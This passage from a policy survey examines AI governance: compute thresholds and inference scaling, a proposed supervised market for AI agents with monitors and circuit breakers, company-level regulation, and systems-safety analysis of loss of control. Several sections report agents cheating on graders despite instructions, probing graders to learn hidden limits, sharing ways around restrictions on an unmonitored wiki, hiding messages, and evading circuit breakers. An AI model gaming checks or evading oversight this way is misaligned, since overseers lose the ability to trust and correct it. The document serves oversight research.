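The largest estimate concerns inference compute. It starts from the approximation that training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP, and producing one token takes about 2*N*. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given training budget increase *N* and *D* in proportion. Training compute then grows with the square of *N*, so compute per token grows only with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 100 times as much compute therefore needs only about 10 times as much for each token.

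Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. An operator can use far more by having the model reason at length, or by generating many answers and keeping the best one. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can improve a model's capability about as much as training it with 100 times the compute.

| | Smaller model, normal use | Smaller model, heavy use | Larger model, normal use |
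|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Inference compute per token of final answer | 10^11 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP | 10^12 FLOP |
| Performance on suitable tasks | Lower | Similar to the larger model | Higher |

The smaller model is below both the American and the European thresholds, and heavy use doesn't change its official compute total. (Pistillo and Villalobos use 10^15 in their own example, but that is 10,000 times the normal amount, and 10^14 fits their estimate.) For most tasks, they expect the gains to level off after this point. In mathematics and coding, they think a 100,000-fold to million-fold increase may be equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training.

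These estimates depend on being able to recognise a good answer. In coding, a program can run tests on thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. An attacker trying to exploit a software flaw might have a similarly clear sign of success, but someone designing a biological weapon couldn't easily test thousands of designs.

The evidence is also fairly old. In one experiment with AlphaCode, a 2022 programming model, making 10 times as many attempts helped about as much as using 5 times the training compute. In another, from 2024, using 1,000 times as much inference compute on a coding test helped more than using 100 times as much training compute. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so "normal" use may now involve much of this extra inference compute.

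Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that no single exchange rate between training compute and reasoning compute will fit current models. More reasoning greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup but hardly changed it in the adapted one, where the score was already near its maximum. These tests didn't compare models with different amounts of training, so they can't replace the older estimates.

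### Whether regulators could count these gains

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the thresholds to account for each technique. The last two figures in the table come from applying their estimates of inference gains to the American threshold.

| Source of capability | Estimated gain | Adjusted version of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable above about 15% of original compute | 10^26, including fine-tuning above the cut-off |
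| Model reuse | Up to 10-fold | 10^25 |
| Model expansion | 1.25- to 4.2-fold | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| Inference, most tasks | About 100-fold | 10^24 |
| Inference, mathematics and coding | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 10^22 to 10^23 |

Fine-tuning and expansion are the easiest to count because the developer does the training and can record it. Earlier work by other firms is harder to count, though a developer could pass on a model's running compute total whenever it shares the weights.

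A rule covering distillation would require regulators to know where a model's training data came from. From the outside, a distillation run looks like any other training run of the same size. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost every new model learns something from older ones. The rule would need to specify how much of this learning counts as distillation. New York's original clause excluded very small projects by setting a compute cost threshold of $5 million, but regulators would still have had to establish which model was the teacher.

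Inference compute is even harder to count because it isn't a fixed property of a model. One customer may use 10^11 FLOP per token and another 10^14, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn how much either used. Regulators could assume the heaviest plausible use, but the threshold would then be so low that it excluded almost no models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024 and acknowledged that monitoring them all would be difficult.

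They also suggest that cost may limit the problem, since an operator has to pay for heavy inference every time someone uses the model. In the example above, training the smaller model saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but each token of a final answer takes about 10^14 FLOP more than it would with the larger model. The extra inference cancels the saving after about a trillion tokens, so a popular service would do better to train the larger model.

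An attacker needs far fewer answers. A million tokens would take 10^20 FLOP, or about four days on one A100 chip at its rated speed. The compute required therefore discourages companies from avoiding the threshold this way for a mass-market product, but gives little protection against one determined user.

Counting all four techniques perfectly would still leave out most of what happens when people combine models. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolds as a subject for further research. One could add up the inference compute of a team of agents, but Kim and colleagues found that the team's success also depends on how its members divide the work. One also cannot simply multiply the gains in the table to find the combined effect of several techniques, because the experiments measured each one separately.

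### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over several places doesn't change its total compute, so the state laws count it the same way, but a trigger that applies to single clusters can miss it. Under Executive Order 14110, a company with two separate data centres, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would have been above the reporting level in total but below it at each site. Google had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres by the end of 2023. Projects that pool computers over the internet are much smaller. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and would have needed about 200 times as much compute to reach the American threshold. If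 such a project did reach it, regulators might struggle to identify a responsible developer, although New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds and repair them. Like Heim and Koessler, they value compute as an easy first filter despite its imprecision. A developer can plan for a compute threshold, but it can't know in advance exactly how well a model will score on a cyberattack test, and it may disagree with a regulator about whether the test was fair.

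The uncounted techniques also help large models. If heavy inference makes a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^26 FLOP model, the developer of the larger model can use heavy inference too and will usually stay ahead. Training compute can therefore remain a reasonable guide to which developers are at the frontier, even when it poorly predicts what any one model can do. That may be good enough for laws that mainly require leading companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. It is much less adequate for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a weapon or cyberattack is no less dangerous when better models exist elsewhere.

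Algorithmic progress widens this difference every year. If algorithms kept improving at Anthropic's estimated rate of 2.8-fold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10^24 three years later. The American threshold is still 10^26, so developers can now build considerably more capable models without reaching it.

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Department to raise the threshold but not lower it. Its sponsors have reason to allow increases, since cheaper computing will bring more firms over any fixed threshold. The investor David Sacks raised that concern in October about another draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, objecting that its threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

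Regulators could reduce the burden on such firms by giving them lighter duties, as the state laws already do for developers with less revenue. But if regulators are only allowed to raise the threshold, they cannot lower it when a new technique makes smaller models dangerous. They would need another power to require tests of a model below the threshold, like the European Commission's power to designate individual models.

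## A proposal from Google DeepMind researchers to monitor networks of agents

Compute counts, capability scores and perplexity all describe one model at a time. In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed monitoring networks of agents as well as individual agents (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025). *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents deal with each other in supervised markets, where activity would slow automatically if the group became too capable too quickly. Many parts of the scheme have not been built, and it depends on someone being able to see what agents from rival companies do together.

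### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods are designed for AGI that arrives as one model, built by a developer who can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI might first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents with complementary skills, none general on its own. The agents would pass each task to whichever member did it best, and split up tasks that no member could do alone.

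The idea builds on Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services working together, each limited to certain tasks, than from a single all-purpose agent. Such limits can protect people, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that combining narrow systems can remove the protection. In the paper's example, one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises new chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. Such a network could be dangerous long before anyone called it AGI, so the proposal matters for ordinary capability thresholds even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong.

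Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A summarises the results. The example explains the mechanism well, but this job doesn't need specialists. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the successful finance teams consisted of copies of one model.

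The reasons to expect specialists are mainly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models become cheap, a specialist may still cost slightly less for its own task. Demand would then support a great many narrow agents, along with software to distribute work among them. In this scenario, AGI would be what Tomašev and colleagues call a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct and check the work.

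How soon this could happen depends on how easily agents can connect. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, help them find and use each other's skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow faster than its safeguards if the cost falls to almost nothing. Skills might accumulate gradually, or better software for distributing tasks might suddenly make the existing agents much more capable as a group. The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

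### Whether one model will come first

Several works from 2026 also argue that general intelligence could come from groups of agents or models. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents, and *Holos* (2026) presents a web-scale system of agents as a possible route. *Position* (2026) argues that enlarging a single model is not the only path to general intelligence, partly because no model leads on every benchmark. That is a good reason to combine models, but a model can be general without being the best at everything.

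The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a collection of specialised experts would count as general intelligence even if no single principle united them. None of these arguments shows that such a collection will outperform the best single model before that model becomes general.

Other work from Google DeepMind describes the opposite order. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes agents that are already general combining into larger units, such as fully automated companies, that can solve problems no single agent could. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) lists better coordination as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself.

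The economic argument explains why businesses would keep using cheap specialists, but an expensive general model could exist alongside them, so the argument doesn't settle which comes first. Single models have also improved a good deal since Tomašev and colleagues noted that most could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and specialists have less to add as single models become good at a wider range of tasks.

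The largest known groups of agents don't look much like a patchwork economy either. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, an investor's essay, reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem, and had an answer 88 hours later. Those agents all worked for one company, as did the ones that attacked Hugging Face. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, most groups of agents in use today still have a single operator, though networks with many owners are beginning to appear. For the next few years, many copies of one strong model may therefore be a more pressing concern than a patchwork of weak models. The copies are also easier to monitor, because one company can record everything its agents send each other.

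### Signs that a patchwork has formed

A network of agents that grows by itself has no release date, so developers can't test it before release as they would a new model. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities.

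Benchmarks for single agents would miss much of this. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) similarly expect economic change to depend on how well agents coordinate as well as on individual skill. Measuring what a group can do beyond its members' individual abilities is difficult because each member must also be tested alone, preferably with the group's whole computing budget. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025) offers a possible formal basis in "coalitional skill games", a framework for studying how agents with different skills can form groups that do more than any member could alone.

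Tomašev and colleagues would also look at which agents work together. In a graph of the network, each agent is a point and a line joins any two that work together. A group of *k* agents has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible lines, and its density is the share of those lines that exist. Suppose a network of 1,000 agents has 5,000 lines, a density of 1 percent, but ten of the agents share 40 of their 45 possible lines, a density of 89 percent. If a cluster like this lasted and its members exchanged a lot of information, it might be what the paper calls an "intelligence core".

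Agents that interact often might just be doing routine work such as payroll, so Tomašev and colleagues pay particular attention to clusters that are also gathering resources and suddenly getting better at solving problems. They note that existing methods for finding clusters come from the study of human social networks and would need to be adapted. Agents can copy themselves, restart under new names or act through others, so a cluster could persist even if every node in it changed.

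The researchers think a patchwork might emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, so thresholds may need to be supplemented by monitoring trends. Suppose the hardest task a network can complete would take a person 4 hours, and that this figure grows by 25 percent a month. A threshold of 40 hours would give no signal until month 11. But by month 3 the figure would be 7.8 hours, and anyone following the trend could predict the crossing eight months ahead. If better coordination software then raised the growth rate to about 56 percent a month, the remaining time would shrink from eight months to four. Someone monitoring the trend could detect this change while the network was still far below 40 hours.

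But trends are slow to measure. Even within a single company, Anthropic, a year of benchmark scores was not enough to establish whether progress had doubled in speed. An overnight jump, which Tomašev and colleagues consider possible, also would not show up in a trend beforehand. Thresholds are still useful in that case if somebody measures the network often enough.

### A market with gates and brakes

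The proposed remedy has four layers: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Every agent in the market, including any created by another agent, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. Each would have to meet standards for resisting attacks and shutting down reliably. Shutting down an agent would also have to stop any subtasks it had passed to others, which might otherwise keep running. Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and information it could use.

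Agents would trade in an environment separated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Approved gateways would supply outside data, and people would check consequential actions before they took effect. An agent might have to put down a deposit before taking on a high-risk job, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A tamper-resistant record of decisions and transactions would let investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents.

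Fees would discourage behaviour that hurts other participants. For example, repeated material in a shared database would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay more to add text that was 95 percent redundant than to add something new. Small charges on each interaction could also discourage agents from flooding others with requests.

If activity still became dangerous, automatic controls would take over.

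| Control | Possible triggers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A rapid rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or fast creation of new tools | Higher charges or speed limits for some agents, up to a pause on all non-essential activity |
| Capability cap | Concentration of computing power, an agent rapidly creating others, or a sudden rise in benchmark success | Quarantine and strict limits on resources |
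| Emergency change to the market | A need to stop further acceleration quickly | Switching off risky functions, such as tools for self-modification, or slowing contact between agents |

The controls have to be automatic because networks can change faster than people can respond. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden stock market collapse. In a more recent Google DeepMind test, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14 percent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. A quarter of the group reported the cheating, so other agents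 could be a useful source of warnings, though relying on them alone would be risky.

People would supervise the automatic controls, and independent teams would attack the market to find its weaknesses. Outside the market, the law could treat a group of agents somewhat like a company, which can be liable even when no single employee is responsible for the harm. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market. But insurers normally base prices on past losses, and there have been few serious AI failures.

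The case for using several layers is that one can catch what another misses. As a hypothetical example, if each of the four layers misses one danger in ten and their failures are independent, all four together miss only one in 10,000. Tomašev and colleagues state that the failures must be independent, but this may be hard to achieve because the market's rules, the monitors, the courts and the insurers would all rely heavily on the same records. Agents that found a way to communicate without leaving a trace in those records could get past several layers at once.

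### New thresholds for the whole network

Tomašev and colleagues would apply the capability caps when monitoring finds that "certain capability thresholds have been breached", but they give no figures for these thresholds. Unlike rules about single models, their proposal would apply to groups of agents, so a group could trigger a cap even if every agent in it had passed its own tests.

Some of the triggers could still miss a series of small steps. A cap that applied only when a network's success rate on a test rose by more than 10 percentage points in a month would miss a steady gain of 5 points a month, unless a second limit applied to the total gain since a fixed date. Trend monitoring might also catch the gradual rise, but someone would have to set another threshold for how much growth was too much.

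Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. They would therefore keep the exact triggers secret and change them over time, much as financial auditors do. This would make evasion harder, but it would also sacrifice predictability, one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, because honest companies could not know in advance what activity might get their agents suspended.

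A large group of agents might soon discover a hidden limit anyway. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some agents agreed to sacrifice their own results so that others could learn how the grader worked. Agents could find a hidden limit the same way, with a few triggering it while the rest watched.

### Who could see the whole graph

The search for dense clusters assumes that someone has a complete map of contacts between agents. When the agents belong to rival companies, each company normally sees only its own agents' dealings. The table below assumes that every agent in a cluster belongs to a different company and works with all the others.

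| Agents in the cluster | Links between them | Links one company can see | Share visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 4% |

A company can see only the links that involve its own agent. In a cluster of ten, its records show one agent with nine contacts, which could easily be a purchasing assistant with nine suppliers. The company can't see the 36 links among the other agents that make the cluster dense. To measure the density, it would need records from at least eight of its rivals.

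The companies that supply the underlying models see a different part of the network. Each company may be able to read what many customers' agents send to its model, but it can't see what goes to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model on a private computer. Hammond and colleagues warn that measuring emergent abilities may require information about deployed agents that neither outsiders nor other model providers can get. *Virtual Agent Economies* also acknowledges that perhaps no single party could observe the whole system's state.

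The supervised market is meant to solve this problem. If all the agents have registered identities and record their dealings in one place, the operator can assemble the full graph. But companies would have to trust the operator with detailed information about their suppliers, customers and methods. The operator could give the raw records only to independent overseers, but competing companies would still have good reason to worry about leaks.

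The operator could also see only what happened inside the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that many companies and users together determine how sealed off a market is from the rest of the economy, and no one of them controls it. A company that joined would accept fees, delays and inspections that its competitors could avoid by staying out. Tomašev and colleagues want international rules to prevent safe havens, but no such rules exist yet for agent markets.

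Agents may also find channels that nobody thought to monitor. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on a German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. About three weeks later, other OpenAI agents began using the message board behind the Hugging Face attack. In both cases one company owned the agents and could in principle have recorded all their messages, but it did not notice the channel immediately.

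These incidents weaken Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI because interactions between agents are more visible than one model's internal reasoning. The interactions are visible only if the agents use known channels and write messages that overseers can understand. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents hid messages inside ordinary-looking communication.

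### Leaks, costs and capture

Even with better visibility, safety and usefulness would conflict. A sealed market would be safest, but its agents could not do anything useful for people outside it. Each connection to the real world makes the market more useful but also gives dangerous activity another way to spread. Having people approve important actions helps only while there are few enough actions to check. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a capable network might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers, and they recommend starting with narrow uses that are easier to control.

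Safety checks also take time and money. If they add 10 percent to an agent's price, and customers can't tell which agents are safer, customers will tend to buy the cheaper ones. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare this to a fishing fleet in which 90 boats turn back to avoid whales while 10 carry on and return with a catch. More boats may carry on the next time. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but they admit that the cost and risk of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

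Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, accepts the patchwork hypothesis and proposes building the checks into shared infrastructure, so that a careful agent would no longer be at a disadvantage. Separate parts of the system would set the rules for a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan works for a foundation that is developing this infrastructure with its own digital token, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Sharing the burden of the checks could make competition fairer among participating agents, but it would not help them against agents that stay outside and contribute nothing.

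Shared infrastructure is also a target, because whoever controls the register of identities, the records and the emergency stop could exclude competitors or switch off the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture these controls. Dividing control among several bodies would reduce this danger, but an emergency stop that needs everyone's agreement may come too late, and the researchers don't resolve this conflict.

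### Pilots and research in 2026

Researchers have begun to test parts of the idea. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an artificial market developed at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually take on specialised roles. The tasks include mathematics, finance and computer hardware design. The researchers mainly want to learn whether market rules help agents solve hard problems together. If they do, a market meant to restrain a group of agents could also make it more capable, so experiments like this would be a good place to test the proposed monitors and brakes.

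In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the partners, names *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of three papers that inspired the fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that when groups suddenly develop new abilities, "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions". The fund therefore covers realistic test environments, the study of how collective abilities grow, the security of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents already in use. Applications closed in August, and decisions are due in the autumn. The grants last one to two years, so most results are unlikely to appear before late 2027.

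## Proposals to regulate the company or assess the whole deployment

A supervised market for agents would need institutions that do not yet exist, but two other proposals rely on more familiar ones. One would put legal duties on large AI companies, whatever models they build. The other uses methods from aviation and nuclear safety to examine a model together with the people, software and rules around it. Both change what is assessed, and both work best when one organisation controls the agents.

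### A threshold based on spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, which does not represent government policy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on developing or training broadly capable models would count. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

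They describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. Under a light version, a company would regularly disclose whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between these disclosures, it would also report any major decision likely to make its systems substantially more capable or add a serious risk. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for risky decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

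The main argument for regulating companies is that they change more slowly than their technology. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering and outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill. A rule based on a company's spending could have covered OpenAI without anyone having to work out how much compute the model had used.

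American law already treats many banks and insurers this way. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI services are more like banking, because keeping them safe requires continuous monitoring.

Some dangers also come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if each was safe alone, and a company-wide duty would give the developer a reason to check for such combinations.

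A spending threshold also avoids discouraging developers from testing for dangerous abilities, because a developer's research budget stays the same whatever the tests find. If its duties begin only when it finds such an ability, it has a reason not to look.

### A laboratory, a start-up and a network without an owner

Suppose a large laboratory releases a new version of its model every month, each 1.3 times as capable as the last. A law that applies to new models has to define "new". If every minor change counted, the laboratory would have to file a full report each time, which would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a looser definition would continue to capture the changes that matter. Under their approach, the laboratory would report regularly on all its models, so the law would not have to define when a model is new.

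The reporting interval would then matter a great deal, because a quarterly report would follow a 2.2-fold gain and an annual report a 23-fold gain. The extra duty to report major decisions might never apply, because no single release would bring a substantial improvement. Each report would therefore need to assess total risk, as Anthropic's risk reports do, or compare the latest model with one from a fixed date.

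A company-wide duty would also have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to models in testing, but a law about how a company trains, tests and stores its models would apply at every stage. It could also cover the 1,200 agents on the message board as a group, since they all belonged to OpenAI.

The approach works less well for a start-up that spends $20 million a year on a product combining three other companies' models. Its spending is far below $1 billion, and even with a much larger budget it might not be covered, because the sample wording refers to developing or training models and does not mention connecting existing ones. A useful combination can also cost very little. AISLE spent less than $100 on the experiments in which a small OpenAI model found previously unknown flaws in FreeBSD.

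If one of the three models came from a large developer, that developer would have duties and might have to consider what customers build with its models. But it would see only its own part of the product. If all three came from small firms, nobody would have a duty to test the combination.

Thousands of people could run agents on downloaded models, with the agents hiring each other for parts of larger jobs. No operator would spend much, and no one would direct the whole network. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow a law to treat related companies acting together as one, but these operators would have no common owner and might not know of each other. A victim might also struggle to find someone to sue. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers. Google DeepMind researchers have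 proposed agent markets that would tie each agent to a legal owner, but only inside the market.

### Evasion and smaller developers

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting a $1.5 billion budget between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such tricks. Banking regulators, for example, have tests for whether companies are under common control. There are also so few frontier developers that such an attempt would be easy to spot.

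Deciding which costs belong to AI research could be harder. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could leave out substantial parts of their work if the rules ignored repeated computation and abandoned lines of development. A broad test of annual research spending has an advantage over counting the cost of one finished model because it would include most of this work automatically. The paper also supports excluding freely available resources. That is reasonable for accounting, but a firm could then build on an open-weight model that was very expensive to train without any of that expense counting as its own spending.

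The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, but they think it would still be necessary because the largest developers would pose some risks first or more severely. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models.

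This problem is closer now than when the proposal was written. In 2026, open-weight models were about half a year behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, and GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. A law aimed at a few American companies would cover the developers most likely to produce a new danger, but it would protect the public for only a few months before other developers caught up.

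Caputo (2025) questions whether size will remain a good guide to the frontier. Regulators could focus on a few large companies because progress required enormous pre-training runs, and Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. That prediction now looks premature, since OpenAI's chief scientist still credits pre-training with most of a model's intelligence and the company was planning its largest training run in 2026.

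### How far laws already use company size

California and New York impose some duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But those laws cover a company only if it trains, or sets out to train, a model with enough compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar mix of company and model criteria, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law, and think it could be a sensible intermediate step. This approach would still not cover a company that achieved dangerous results with many smaller models.

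Tests based on revenue and research spending also cover different companies. A new laboratory might spend $2 billion on research before selling anything. It would then meet the proposed spending test but not the states' revenue test. In the EU, a provider's turnover affects the maximum fine, but the systemic-risk duties depend on the model.

A law can cover the right companies but impose duties that are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with frontier risks. A company could comply by publishing a poor plan and following it.

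US officials have been considering a body that could set more demanding rules. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law and bind every frontier developer. Companies could appeal its decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body or that it would over-regulate. The proposal tries to address these concerns through careful design of the body's governance and government supervision. This design would matter a great deal because the companies with the most relevant expertise are also the ones the body would regulate.

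### Three ways to examine a deployment

A company that accepts responsibility for all its agents still has to decide what to examine. Capability tests focus on the model, but safety engineers in other industries have long known that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. A warning may reach the right person too late, or two teams may each assume the other is checking something.

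Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for problems of this kind in an imagined AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write and change the company's code. They based the company on public documents and gave it reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, restricted access and human review of new code. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

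They rejected some common methods of risk analysis. A fault tree, for example, traces an accident back to failed parts, but control might weaken gradually without any part failing. A numerical risk model needs a probability for each step, but there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate these probabilities. They used three other methods, each to answer a different question about the company.

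| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Does the written plan say who controls what, and how they will know when to act? | No named person or team has the power to pause or restrict the agent |
| STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) | How could someone's action, or failure to act, make the system unsafe? | An order to stop the agent arrives after it has done harm |
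| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Could ordinary variation in everyone's work add up to an accident? | Several safeguards gradually weaken at the same time |

For STECA, Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and current laws into one description of a typical developer. They found about 50 gaps. The documents describe many technical barriers in detail, such as restrictions on which commands an agent can run, but not who updates the rules behind those barriers. One named role can allow wider use of a model before an audit, but no equivalent role can narrow it.

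They also found an aggregation loophole in the safeguards themselves. Reviewers check each change to the code separately, and no one is clearly responsible for the combined effect of many changes on security. A hundred small exceptions could leave the company much less secure even if each seemed reasonable.

STPA starts with a map of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the map by Carlucci and colleagues, the oversight team supervises the engineers and the agent, who can both change the code. The researchers then looked for actions that could be unsafe. In one example, the oversight team correctly orders the agent to stop, but too late, either because a slow procedure delayed the decision or because the warning did not reach the team in time.

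If an agent acts every ten seconds, an alert appears after 30 minutes, and staff take another 30 minutes to decide what to do, the agent will have taken 360 actions before anyone orders it to stop. A system like OpenAI's, which can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, would allow only three or four more. A faster shutdown would hardly help unless the alert and the decision also came sooner.

One OpenAI team noticed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders handling a related outage did not know how serious the signs were. A hacking test would not have revealed this weakness in the company, whatever the score.

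### Safeguards that weaken in small steps

FRAM is a method for studying what happens when everyone does their job acceptably but not perfectly. Carlucci and colleagues divided the company's work into six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing that code and setting the rules. They considered how small variations in one activity could affect the others.

The most important pattern for gradual risk is that several safeguards can weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions to access rules and remove alarms that have never caught anything. The agent writes more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision makes sense, but all of them come from the same wish to work faster and deal with fewer alerts.

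As in the earlier example of a market's four layers, if four independent safeguards each miss one danger in ten, together they miss one in 10,000. If each gradually worsens until it misses three in ten, together they miss 81 in 10,000. The risk has grown 81-fold although no safeguard has stopped working, and it would grow more if the safeguards tended to miss the same dangers. The model's abilities could stay the same throughout, so repeating its capability tests would not reveal the change.

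A new model can immediately cause a similar problem if the monitoring system is still calibrated for the old one. Two other patterns make human review less independent. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may check only that the code does what the agent says. Over time, the agent writes more of the tests and documents that people use to judge its later work, so its mistakes can become part of the standard.

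Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask for figures that show whether safeguards are still working. These could include the share of agent activity under monitoring, the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The public would see summaries and a trusted auditor would see the details, since publishing everything could help attackers. Comparing these figures with their values on a fixed date would show gradual weakening, just as a fixed baseline shows gradual gains in capability.

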